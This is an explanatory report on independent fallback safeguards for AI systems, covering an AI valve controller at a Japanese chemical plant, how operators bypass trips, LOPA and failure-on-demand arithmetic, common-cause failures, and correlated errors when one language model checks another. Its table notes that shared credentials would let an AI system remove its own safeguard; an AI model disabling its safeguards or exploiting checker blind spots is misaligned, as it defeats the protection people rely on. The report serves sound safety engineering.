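# Independent fallback safeguards for AI systems, and why operators bypass them

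## What an independent fallback safeguard is and how it can fail

An independent fallback safeguard is a backup that prevents or limits harm when an AI system fails, without relying on that system to work. The principle is much older than AI. A steam boiler has a relief valve that opens when the pressure inside overcomes a spring, whatever the stoker or control computer is doing. Chemical plants, aircraft, railways and hospitals have many similar safeguards, and AI systems now work alongside them, setting valves, steering vehicles and issuing commands on company computers.

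This protection can fail in two ways. The mechanism may not act when it has to, for instance because a valve has seized, or it may work but people have ignored it, switched it off or worked around it. Either way, anyone near the equipment is unprotected. The two failures need very different remedies, and whoever installs a safeguard has to deal with both.

### The basic terms

The *primary system* is the AI system that does the work and whose failures the fallback safeguard is there to catch, such as an AI controller on the steam valve of a pressure vessel. The *fallback safeguard* in this example is a pressure switch on the vessel, with its own wire to a second valve that cuts off the steam. The *operator* is the person or team that runs or supervises the primary system, here the shift in the control room. A programmer who sets an AI agent (a program that carries out a task by issuing its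 own commands) to tidy up a database is also an operator.

Once the steam is off and the pressure is back below its limit, the vessel is in a *safe state*, meaning that the hazard is absent or acceptably small. A *demand* is an event in which the safeguard has to act to prevent harm, such as the AI controller holding the steam valve open while the pressure climbs towards what the vessel can bear. A *bypass* is any act that stops a safeguard from working while the primary system runs. For example, a technician who bridges the pressure switch with wire to repair it, and leaves the wire there when production restarts, has bypassed it.

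The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries, distinguish two arrangements that both count as fallback safeguards in this report. An "external safety mechanism" stops or overwrites an AI output that leaves a set range or contradicts another system. An independent safety-related system, such as an interlock (a device that prevents an action or forces a shutdown under set conditions), keeps the equipment safe regardless of the AI system's inputs, internal workings or outputs.

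A check on the AI's output can only catch harm that the output would cause. If the steam valve jams open after a sensible command, the check won't detect the problem, but the pressure switch will still work. The ministries also bar any machine-learning component from holding a safety integrity level, the industry's grade for how dependably a safety function performs, above the lowest of the four. A plant that needs a higher level must get it from something other than the AI.

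### Five kinds of safeguard

Safeguards differ in what they do when a demand comes, and in how much they ask of people at that moment.

| What the safeguard does | Example | Does it depend on a human response? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns a person | An alarm in the control room when a tank is nearly full | Yes, every time |
| Blocks an action | A filter that refuses an AI agent's command to delete a database | No, unless it passes the decision to a person |
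| Takes over control | A simple, verified flight controller that replaces a learned one near a limit | No, though a person may have to decide what happens next |
| Shuts the system down | A pressure trip that cuts off the steam | No if it is automatic; yes if it is a stop button |
| Lets people carry on by hand | A hospital ward that can give medicines from paper records | Yes, for as long as the AI system is out of use |

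The choice among the five depends largely on what safe state is available. Shutting down a steam-heated vessel is enough, because cutting off the heat removes most of the danger. An aircraft in flight has no comparable safe state, so its safeguard has to keep it flying. Runtime assurance does this with a monitor that checks the untrusted controller and hands control to a trusted backup when needed. Blocking a single action is the least disruptive of the five because the primary system keeps running, but for the same reason it helps least when the whole system has gone wrong.

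An alarm protects only if someone notices it, believes it, knows what to do and has time to do it. People can therefore lose its protection by doing nothing, whereas someone has to act to disable an automatic trip. Many installations combine several kinds of safeguard, so that if people miss an alarm, a trip can still operate.

### An AI controller on a distillation column

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR ran an AI controller alongside conventional safeguards on a working plant in Yokkaichi. According to their joint announcement (Yokogawa, 2022), it controlled part of a distillation column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature.

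The AI controlled two valves that were hard to manage. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later case study with interviews of plant staff, the liquid in the column had to stay near a constant level while the plant used as much waste heat as it could, and changes in the weather kept upsetting the balance. The plant's distributed control system (DCS), the computer network that monitors and adjusts the process, could not manage the valves automatically, so operators set them by hand. A Yokogawa consultant recalled in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that they did this every 10 to 15 minutes. The AI changed the valve settings itself, with no person or conventional controller in between.

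The companies reached this point in stages. Yokogawa built a simulation of the plant from its design data, and the AI learned to control it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score which ones work. The companies then checked the model against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and against live data. At this stage the AI only gave advice, and operators entered the values into the DCS themselves. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes the system in this advisory form, with its output limited to the range that the equipment's safe operating specifications allow. Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the plant's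 technical team confirmed that the AI interfaced correctly with the related safety and alarm systems before it took over the valves.

The companies' announcement does not list the equipment the AI could not control, so those limits are harder to establish. Yokogawa and JSR state that existing interlocks and other safety functions ensured safety, that the control system operates together with emergency shutoff devices and fire protection, and that they had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. A diagram in the ministries' summary shows interlocks and alarms with their own input and their own path to the plant, separate from the AI's, but the summary uses the same template diagram for all its cases. Together, the accounts describe an AI that moved two valves, alongside shutdown equipment that could act on the plant whatever the AI did.

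Some of the interlocks may have shared hardware or software with the AI's route to the valves, because the AI sent its commands through Yokogawa's integrated control system, which also contains interlocking functions. The Yokogawa consultant who spoke to Chemical Processing also described limits on the AI's output that the AI learns to respect because training penalises it for moving towards them. Such limits are part of the primary system, and a badly trained model could exceed them. They are a fallback safeguard only if something outside the AI enforces them.

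Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that staff still had to monitor the process from the control room. They could also stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. That meant adjusting these two valves by hand, because the DCS had never been able to run them. This fallback therefore depends on how well operators can do a job that the AI now does for them.

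The trial ended when the plant closed for scheduled maintenance. The controller then resumed operation, and after almost a year the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it. Yokogawa (2023) reported a 40% saving in steam compared with manual control. The company's accounts differ on whether the restarted controller used the old model or a new version. That should make no difference to an interlock with its own sensors. Much of the appeal of independence is that engineers can replace the AI without proving the safeguard again from scratch, provided that the new model does not change the hazards.

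This evidence about the AI is encouraging, though it all comes from the vendor and its customer. It is close to worthless for judging the safeguards, because the companies report no occasion on which an interlock or a shutdown had to act.

### How protection disappears

The emergency valve at a plant like this one stays still during normal production. If it seizes, nobody may notice for years, until the valve is needed. Engineers call the chance that it will fail when needed the probability of failure on demand, and they test the valve periodically to find hidden faults in time. A bypass is different because at least one person knows about it when it begins. The next shift may not know, and a failure probability that covers only the valve, the sensor and the wiring won't change when someone bypasses the valve.

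Many bypasses originate in the trigger, the rule that determines when the safeguard acts. Any trigger can produce two errors. In a *missed demand*, the safeguard fails to act when it should. In a *spurious trip*, it shuts the system down or takes control when there is no demand. Suppose the pressure in the steam-heated vessel normally swings up to 9 bar and the vessel is safe up to 12. A trip at 9.2 bar leaves plenty of margin, but an ordinary fluctuation or a slightly inaccurate sensor will occasionally stop production unnecessarily. A trip at 11.8 bar will hardly ever do so, but the pressure may pass 12 before the steam valve has closed. Moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely. Reducing both requires a better measurement, a faster valve or a stronger vessel.

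A case in the Liaison Council of Three Ministries' summary shows how designers tend to classify the two errors. The engineering firm Chiyoda and the refiner Seibu Oil built an AI system that warns operators of early signs of abnormality. They put missed abnormalities under "risk avoidance", to be made as rare as possible, and false alarms under "performance", to be kept below a certain threshold because they add to operators' workload. That division is reasonable for a single false alarm, but over a year false alarms also become a safety problem, because operators remember them when the next alarm sounds and may not trust it.

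### Misuse and disuse

The standard terms for relying on automation too much or too little come from *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped, which Parasuraman and Riley connect with false alarms in particular.

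The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused their automated navigation system. When it malfunctioned, they let the ship drift far off course until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators showed disuse when they rejected automated controllers and so gave up much of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, says earlier research found that operators often both under-use automated aids and rely on them too much.

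The two words describe how a person relates to one particular piece of automation, rather than a type of person. An operator who works with an AI system and its safeguard has two pieces of automation to judge, and can judge them very differently. In an invented example, an AI controller runs well on 729 days over two years and fails dangerously on one. Its safeguard trips spuriously once a month and correctly on the day of the failure. The operator has then seen the AI fail on one day in 730, while 24 of the safeguard's 25 trips were spurious. Before the failure, every trip had been spurious.

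An operator could reasonably conclude from this record that the AI is reliable and the safeguard is a nuisance. That conclusion is still dangerous, because the one correct trip was the only one anyone needed. The two attitudes also reinforce each other. The more an operator trusts the AI, the more each new trip looks like another safeguard error, and the easier it becomes to justify bypassing the switch with a piece of wire. The same operator then relies too much on the AI (misuse) and too little on the safeguard (disuse) during the same shift.

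The published interviews from Yokkaichi show how trust in an AI system grows, and that a safeguard can contribute to it. They show no distrust of the interlocks. Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that the company had reassured operators by pointing to the existing interlocks and other safety functions. Staff in the Yokogawa case study said they had no worries because the plant had safety instrumentation and they could stop the AI. Later they put the AI's reliability at "100%". By then, their initial confidence in the safeguards had become confidence in the AI, based on a record in which the safeguards, as far as anyone has reported, never had to act.

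The operators had been less sure at the start. During the 35 days, several of them phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they would not have thought of. The run continued without interruption. Everyone involved had a reason to let it run, because the project counted as a success only if the AI kept control for at least 30 days before the maintenance shutdown. Nothing suggests that the operators' doubts were justified. But a stop button that depends on a person works only if that person can recognise when the AI is failing, and the operators could not tell from an unfamiliar valve movement whether it had found a better method or had begun to fail.

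## Setting how much risk the safeguard must remove

No pressure trip is perfectly reliable, and every improvement costs money, be it a better valve, a second sensor or more frequent tests. Whoever specifies a trip therefore has to decide how often it may fail. Engineers in the chemical and oil industries usually do this with layers of protection analysis (LOPA), a method companies developed in the 1990s. They estimate how often an accident would happen without the new safeguard, decide how often they could tolerate it, and specify a safeguard reliable enough to bring the first figure down to the second.

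*Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) says analysts have probably carried out several million of these studies. Bridges and Dowell helped invent the method, and much of the paper criticizes how people use it.

### From the hazard to the required PFD

A LOPA follows one cause to one consequence in five steps:

1. Describe the hazard, meaning what would happen if no protection worked, and how bad it would be.
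2. Estimate the demand frequency, the number of times a year that the cause would put people at risk.
3. List the existing layers of protection and give each a probability of failure on demand (PFD).
4. Set a tolerable frequency for the accident.
5. Calculate the PFD that the new safeguard needs.

The last step is a single division:

required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ (demand frequency × PFDs of the existing layers, multiplied together)

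The arithmetic is easy, but the result is only as good as the inputs, and even the first step can go badly wrong. Before December 2005, most analysts would have expected an overfilled petrol tank to cause a pool fire at worst. That month, a tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England, causing explosions and a five-day fire that cost about £1 billion. Bridges and colleagues remark that the protection now considered necessary would have seemed excessive before the accident. They also see teams overestimate the danger with pressure vessels by assuming a catastrophic failure as soon as the pressure exceeds the relief valve's setting. Manufacturers test such vessels at 130% or 150% of that setting, and a sound one should not rupture below about 300%.

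Analysts estimate the demand frequency from failure records where they have them. British guidance written after Buncefield, the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, limits how low a failure rate they may claim for an ordinary control system. Unless the whole system meets IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instruments, they must assume at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years, even if the plant's own records look better. The rule was not written for AI, but it is hard to see why a learned controller should be allowed a lower rate than a conventional one.

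The tolerable frequency is a policy decision. The Leadership Group's guidance treats an accident that kills one person as broadly acceptable if it is expected less than once in 100,000 years. If it is expected between once in 100,000 years and once in 10,000 years, it is tolerable only if the company has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An accident that kills between 11 and 50 people is broadly acceptable only if it is expected less than once in 10 million years.

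Engineers grade the resulting PFD by safety integrity level (SIL). These are the bands for safeguards that seldom have to act, as given in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a presentation on the general standard for electronic safety systems:

| Level | Average PFD | Factor by which the safeguard reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | More than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | More than 100, up to 1,000 |
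| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | More than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | More than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

Each SIL band covers a tenfold range of PFD, so a specification should give the PFD as well as the level. If a vessel needs a trip with a PFD of 0.02, one with a PFD of 0.09 is in the right band (SIL 1) but is more than four times too likely to fail on demand.

### What earns credit as a layer

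Multiplying PFDs is valid only if the layers fail independently. The Leadership Group therefore accepts a layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer detects the danger, determines what to do and acts in time, without help from another layer. In the simplest form of the method, an independent layer shares no sensor, valve or person with the cause of the accident or with any other layer. The next section covers shared faults, which can be much less obvious than these. A layer is auditable if the company can show through tests and records that the layer still performs as claimed.

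Analysts usually assign an operator's response to an alarm a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, or one failure in ten. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats any claim of a lower PFD as a claim for a full safety instrumented system, to which IEC 61511 applies.

Whether an alarm gets even the 0.1 depends on the cause. In an overpressure study, Beedle (2020) credited the same alarm with 0.1 against one cause and nothing against another, because the alarm was not independent of the second cause. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, lists other claims that HSE would refuse, including those where the operator depends on the ordinary control system's sensor, has to use another layer's valve, or has other demands on their time.

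Bridges and colleagues add that a work group, such as a shift, can earn credit only once in a scenario. The staff at Yokkaichi could answer alarms, stop the AI and run the valves by hand, but the defensible combined PFD is 0.1 because the same people would have to notice the problem each time. Counting these actions as three separate layers would wrongly give 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. An alarm that the AI generates earns no credit against a failure of the AI.

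### An illustrative example

The following figures are invented. An AI controller on a steam-heated vessel causes dangerous overpressure once every two years (0.5 times a year). The vessel already has a relief valve with a PFD of 0.01. The vessel's owner will tolerate a burst once in 10,000 years (0.0001 times a year), which is the upper limit of what is tolerable for a single death under the British guidance. For simplicity, nothing else causes overpressure.

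With the relief valve alone, the vessel bursts 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years. That is 50 times too often. The owner decides to add a trip that cuts off the steam, and its required PFD is

0.0001 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.02

This target depends heavily on how reliable the relief valve is. Bridges and colleagues report that several companies checked their sites and found relief valve PFDs between 0.001 and 0.02. In 1% to 4% of cases, staff had also left a block valve beside the relief valve closed, which disables the relief valve, even though a tag marked the block valve as sealed open. The committee for an industry handbook therefore set the PFD of a relief valve with a block valve beside it at 0.1 until a site proves that it does better. With that figure, the trip in the example would need a PFD of 0.002, which is SIL 2. Under the Japanese guidelines described earlier, a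 machine-learning component could not hold that grade.

Suppose that the valve really does achieve 0.01. The designer now has to check whether a proposed trip meets the target of 0.02. Its dangerous undetected failure rate, written λ, is the yearly rate of hidden faults that would stop the trip from working. The standard approximation is

average PFD = λ × T ÷ 2

where T is the time between proof tests. The 2 is there because a fault can start at any moment between two tests, so on average it lies hidden for half the interval. If λ is 0.02 a year and staff test the trip once a year, the average PFD is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01. The trip meets its target with a factor of two to spare. The average conceals a steady rise, from almost zero just after a test to about 0.02 just before the next one.

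The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault, and that demands are rare. Bridges and colleagues set the limit at two demands per test interval. If this trip had to act ten times a year, multiplying ten by 0.01 would overestimate the missed demands at 0.1 a year. The trip breaks only 0.02 times a year, and the first missed demand would reveal the fault, so the better estimate is 0.02.

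That correction is for equipment that stays broken until someone repairs it. It doesn't help with a filter that checks an AI agent's commands and misjudges 1% of the harmful ones, because the filter can fail on each new harmful command. If the agent issues 1,000 of them a year, about ten will get through.

### What bypass does to the result

So far the trip has been in service all year. Let b be the share of demands that arrive while someone has bypassed it. The trip fails on all of those, and on the rest it fails at its usual rate:

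effective PFD = b + (1 − b) × PFD

| Share of demands during bypass (b) | Effective PFD of the trip | Burst vessels a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0595 | 0.0003 |
| 0.4 | 0.406 | 0.002 |

At b = 0.05, the effective PFD is about three times the target of 0.02. Meeting the target requires b to be no more than about 0.01, which allows about 88 hours of bypass a year if demands are spread evenly.

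Repairs alone should not use up that much time. Kenexis, a process-safety firm, gives the example of a plant with 100 safety instruments, each of which fails once in 20 years and takes 72 hours to repair. Repairs at that plant would require an expected 360 hours of bypass a year, or 3.6 hours per instrument. But a technician who forgets to remove a bypass before a four-day weekend uses up the trip's whole annual allowance.

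The more reliable a safeguard is, the less time it can be bypassed. *Using Time-at-Risk to Set Maximum Time That an IPL Can Be Bypassed* (Bridges, 2022) allows a layer with a PFD of 0.1 to be bypassed for 73 days a year, one with 0.01 for 7.3 days and one with 0.001 for less than 18 hours. For the trip in the example, Bridges's limit would be twice the 88 hours, because he lets the PFD rise to 0.03 rather than 0.02.

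All these limits in hours assume that demands are no more likely during a bypass than at other times, but often they are. *Accounting for Human Error Probability in SIL Verification*, a 2012 paper by William Bridges and Hal Thomas, gives two typical ways a trip ends up disabled: staff bypass it after a spurious trip and forget to restore it, or they bypass it to get through a start-up. Suppose the vessel's operators use all 88 of their hours for start-ups and other awkward operations, and 40% of dangerous overpressures happen during those hours. The bypass log would show the permitted 1% of the year, but b would be 0.4 and the effective PFD would be 0.406, about 20 times the target. Better equipment would make almost no difference, because even a trip that never broke down would have an effective PFD of 0.4.

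Engineers disagree about whether to include bypasses in this calculation. SINTEF's *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010), a Norwegian handbook, notes that IEC 61508 requires numbers only for random hardware failures. SINTEF also quantifies many human and design errors, but it keeps known downtime separate because it assumes that staff take extra precautions when they know a safeguard is out of service. Bridges and colleagues want a layer's PFD to include everything that can disable the layer, including bypasses, and warn that a safeguard with a calculated SIL 3 may perform at SIL 1 in practice. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* offers a sensible rule for counting known downtime, which is to include it only if the equipment continues to operate. Every bypass counts under that rule, since the primary system is still running.

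SINTEF's assumption about precautions can be checked with numbers, though. Suppose that during each bypass a dedicated person watches an independent pressure gauge, can shut off the steam by hand and is credited with the usual PFD of 0.1. At b = 0.05, the effective PFD is then 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.015, which is within the target again. At b = 0.4 it is 0.046, still more than twice the target.

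### Where an AI system upsets the numbers

The least certain number in the example is the 0.5 demands a year, which would take years of experience with the controller to support. If a system has a constant failure rate and has run for a year without a dangerous failure, the rate could still be as high as three a year, at the usual 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.5 takes six years without a dangerous failure. Even if nothing dangerous happened during the 35-day trial at Yokkaichi, the trial alone could not rule out a rate of about 30 a year.

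An AI system may not stay the same for six years, and after a model update, the old record is evidence about a different controller. The average can also hide a bad version. Suppose the owner installs a new version every year, and three versions in four cause no overpressure while the fourth causes it twice. The average is still 0.5 a year, but in the bad version's year the vessel's expected burst frequency, even with no bypass, is 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002, twice the tolerable figure.

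New uses have a similar effect and are easy to miss. The Leadership Group warns that the number of times a tank is filled, or the size of a typical delivery, can change in the normal course of business without anyone realising that the LOPA no longer holds. In AI systems, the demand frequency changes just as routinely when a manager asks the controller to save more steam or a programmer gives an agent access to another database, even though nobody has altered the safeguard.

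Design faults are a deeper problem because they have no constant failure rate. Valves seize at unpredictable moments, but an average rate describes a large group of similar valves well enough. A mistake in a program, or a gap in what a model has learned, is there from the first day. It may go unnoticed for years, then cause a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Putting λ into the PFD formula makes little sense for such a fault, and testing twelve times as often won't help unless a test happens to reproduce those conditions. SINTEF adds a separate term for failures that tests miss, and one of its examples is a software error introduced while updating a safety system's logic. The term is a useful reminder of such failures, but its value for a new AI system is largely a guess.

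### Why use the numbers at all

These calculations are imprecise even without AI. Bridges and colleagues consider a typical input accurate only to within a factor of ten either way. They note that the calculations behind nuclear power licences put the chance of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor-year, while five meltdowns have been publicly reported in about 9,000 reactor-years. That makes the real rate hundreds of times higher than the calculated one, though the comparison is crude because it combines very different reactors and countries. Bridges and colleagues conclude that any result below 0.0001 a year is meaningless, because errors by the people who operate and maintain all the layers would outweigh everything else. The 0.00005 in the example, which assumes that nobody ever bypasses the trip, is already below that threshold.

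They also think that companies use LOPA far too often. An experienced team can judge most scenarios equally well without it, and the originators expected it to be necessary for perhaps 1% to 5% of them. Overuse also creates safety risks. Companies that ask what integrity level a trip needs, without first asking whether they need another trip, end up with too many. The extra trips cause spurious shutdowns, and each restart brings its own risks.

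The method's originators still recommend it, but they advise users to distrust the numbers and believe the comparison between alternatives. In the example, the owner could spend money on halving the trip's hardware failure rate or on keeping the trip in service during start-ups. With b at 0.4, halving the failure rate reduces the effective PFD from 0.406 to 0.403, while ending the bypasses reduces it to 0.01. A tenfold error in the demand frequency would change the estimated number of burst vessels, but not which option is the better buy.

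Writing down a rough demand frequency also lets the owner check it against what happens. If overpressure occurs at random 0.5 times a year on average, the chance of three or more demands in one year is about 1.4%. An owner who sees three in the first year after a model update should assume that the estimate is wrong and redo the analysis. Without a written estimate, the owner may take the three trips only as evidence that the safeguard works.

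## Making the safeguard independent of the AI system

Analysts calculate a required PFD by assuming that the layers fail independently. A *common-cause failure* is one fault or condition that disables two or more things the analyst counted as separate. It can make the result wrong even when every individual figure is correct.

The trip on the steam-heated vessel from the last section has a PFD of 0.01 against a target of 0.02. The owner could save money by connecting the trip to the pressure sensor that the AI controller already uses. If that sensor stuck at 8 bar, slightly below the controller's setpoint, the controller would let in more steam. The trip would also read 8 bar and would not activate, so the same fault would both create the demand on the trip and disable it.

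Suppose that 10% of demands arise in this way. They affect the result just as demands during a bypass do:

effective PFD = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

That is more than five times the target. Even if the relief valve works as assumed, the vessel would burst about once in 1,800 years, compared with the tolerable once in 10,000. A more reliable trip would barely help, since halving its own failure rate lowers the effective PFD only to 0.1045. Adding a second pressure sensor with its own connection to the vessel lowers the effective PFD to about 0.01. To meet the target, no more than about 1% of demands can come from a shared fault, and demands that occur while the trip is bypassed count toward the same 1%.

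### Finding what the two share

An engineer can look for shared dependencies in four steps:

1. Draw the route from measurement to action for the AI system, and another for the safeguard. Include everything that each one needs in order to work, such as electricity, a login and the technician who calibrates it.
2. Trace both routes back to their origins and mark whatever appears on both.
3. For each shared item, ask whether its failure could cause a demand and whether the same failure would stop the safeguard from acting. Deal first with the items where both answers are yes.
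4. Separate the item, or arrange for its failure to bring the system to a safe state. If neither is practical, estimate the share of demands it would cause and put that share into the formula above.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) maps the functions of a self-driving car and draws an arrow wherever a fault in one can spread to another. It defines two functions as independent if no chain of arrows leads from either to the other. By that definition, a lane detector and an obstacle detector are independent even though they read the same sensors. The definition helps to decide whether a safety monitor can use the lane detector's output, but anyone looking for common causes also has to trace faults back to the sensors, a step that is easy to miss.

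The table applies the procedure to the dependencies that AI systems and their safeguards most often share.

| Shared dependency | How one fault can defeat both | How to separate it, and the main cost | What separation buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A sensor sticks low, so the AI adds steam and the trip sees nothing wrong | A second sensor with its own connection; more equipment to calibrate and more spurious trips | Protection when a false reading causes the demand |
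| Data | A wrong vessel limit in a database misleads both | The safeguard keeps its own copy of the few values it needs; staff have to update two copies | Protection against a wrong entry or a corrupted file |
| Power | A power cut leaves the steam valve open and the trip dead | A separate supply, or a valve that closes when power fails; the latter is cheap but stops production at every power cut | A safe state during a power cut |
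| Network | The safeguard's signal cannot reach the valve | A direct wire; cabling and less convenient remote access | A safeguard that works when the network is down |
| Cloud provider | An outage stops the AI system and the standby that should replace it | A local machine or a second provider; extra fees and skills | A working fallback during the outage |
| Credentials | One login can change both the work and the safeguard | Separate accounts under different people; slower changes | The AI system cannot remove its own safeguard |
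| Software | Both contain the same faulty library | Separate, preferably simpler code; a second program to write and maintain | Protection against many bugs, but not against a wrong specification |
| Training data | Neither model has seen a rare condition | Different data, or a safeguard without machine learning; new data may be very expensive | Different blind spots, though the difference is hard to measure |
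| Model family | The checking model makes the same mistake as the model it checks | A model from another developer; a second contract and more integration work | A modest reduction in shared errors |
| Maintenance staff | A technician miscalibrates both sensors in one afternoon | Different people or different days; more visits | A chance to notice a mistake before it reaches both |
| Assumptions | Both designs assume that the vessel will never hold another chemical | A review by someone outside both teams; time, and possibly a redesign | A chance to find a hazard that both designs leave out |

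A shared power supply is often the easiest of these dependencies to deal with, because a spring can close the valve when the electricity fails. Assumptions that the safeguard shares with the AI system are the hardest, because they don't appear on any wiring diagram.

### Two channels that fail together

The owner of the vessel could also buy a second trip, with its own sensor and valve, so that either trip can cut off the steam. Each has the same hidden failure rate as before, λ = 0.02 a year, and staff test both once a year. If the two fail independently, the standard approximation for their combined PFD is

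(λ × T)² ÷ 3 = 0.02² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.00013

This is slightly worse than 0.01 × 0.01, because both trips are most likely to be broken at the same time of year, just before the test.

Two identical trips won't fail independently, though. They may corrode in the same damp cabinet or contain parts from the same bad batch. Engineers describe this overlap with the *beta factor* (β), the share of a channel's failures that hit both channels. If β is 0.1, the combined PFD is

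((1 − β) × λ × T)² ÷ 3 + β × λ × T ÷ 2 ≈ 0.00011 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011

Faults that hit both trips raise the probability of failure on demand (PFD) to eight times the figure for independent failures, which reduces an apparent SIL 3 to SIL 2. The second trip is still well worth having, because one trip alone has a PFD of 0.01. But these shared faults account for about 90% of the remaining failure probability, so a third identical trip would achieve almost nothing. Using a different make of sensor or a separate cabinet for the second trip might halve β, the fraction of failures that affect both trips, and so bring the PFD down to about 0.0006.

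The method's weakness is that β is largely a matter of judgement, because shared failures are too rare for most sites to measure it from their own records. β is also a poor guide to design mistakes. If both trips run the same program, any input that triggers a mistake in one triggers it in the other, so β for that kind of failure is effectively 1.

### Programs written by different people

One way to seek independence is N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. If the versions fail independently, two of them will very rarely be wrong about the same input.

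In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

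Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But on some inputs eight programs failed together, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* puts the average failure rate at 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a vote among three, about 17 times better. If every program had failed at the average rate and independently of the others, the vote would have failed at a rate of about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015, an improvement of nearly 500 times.

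The reply answers Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They had objected that Knight and Leveson tested a casual process with classroom programmers, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Avizienis expected a rigorous process to remove most faults before acceptance. He cited an experiment at his university, UCLA, in which teams removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

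Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. In their experiment, programs often failed on the same input because of mistakes that looked unrelated, and the UCLA group had published no test of whether failures coincided. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a method closely related to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. This account takes the critics' views only from Knight and Leveson's quotations, but Knight and Leveson clearly had the better evidence on independence. It was fair to ask how far a more careful process would reduce the overlap, but neither side had tested this.

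AI has made it much cheaper to produce extra versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five agent systems with various models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

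Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all failures. Some groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of the programs shared a mistake.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern over a wider range of tasks. They used programs written by 12 language models for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain there would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, that percentage fell below 30%. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model.

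A second version of the same program therefore adds some protection, but nobody can justify multiplying the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail together. A safeguard has an advantage because it doesn't have to repeat the AI's job. The controller has to work out how much steam the vessel needs, whereas the trip only compares a pressure with a limit. A programmer who misunderstands the first problem has no particular reason to get the second one wrong.

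### One language model checking another

Many safeguards for AI agents need judgement, and developers often use a second language model to provide it. The second model reads a proposed command or answer and decides whether to let it through. This gives less protection the more often both models make mistakes on the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

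Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might expect. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models from different developers on the first leaderboard, and seven points more often on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. Better models make fewer errors, but a checker may share a larger proportion of them.

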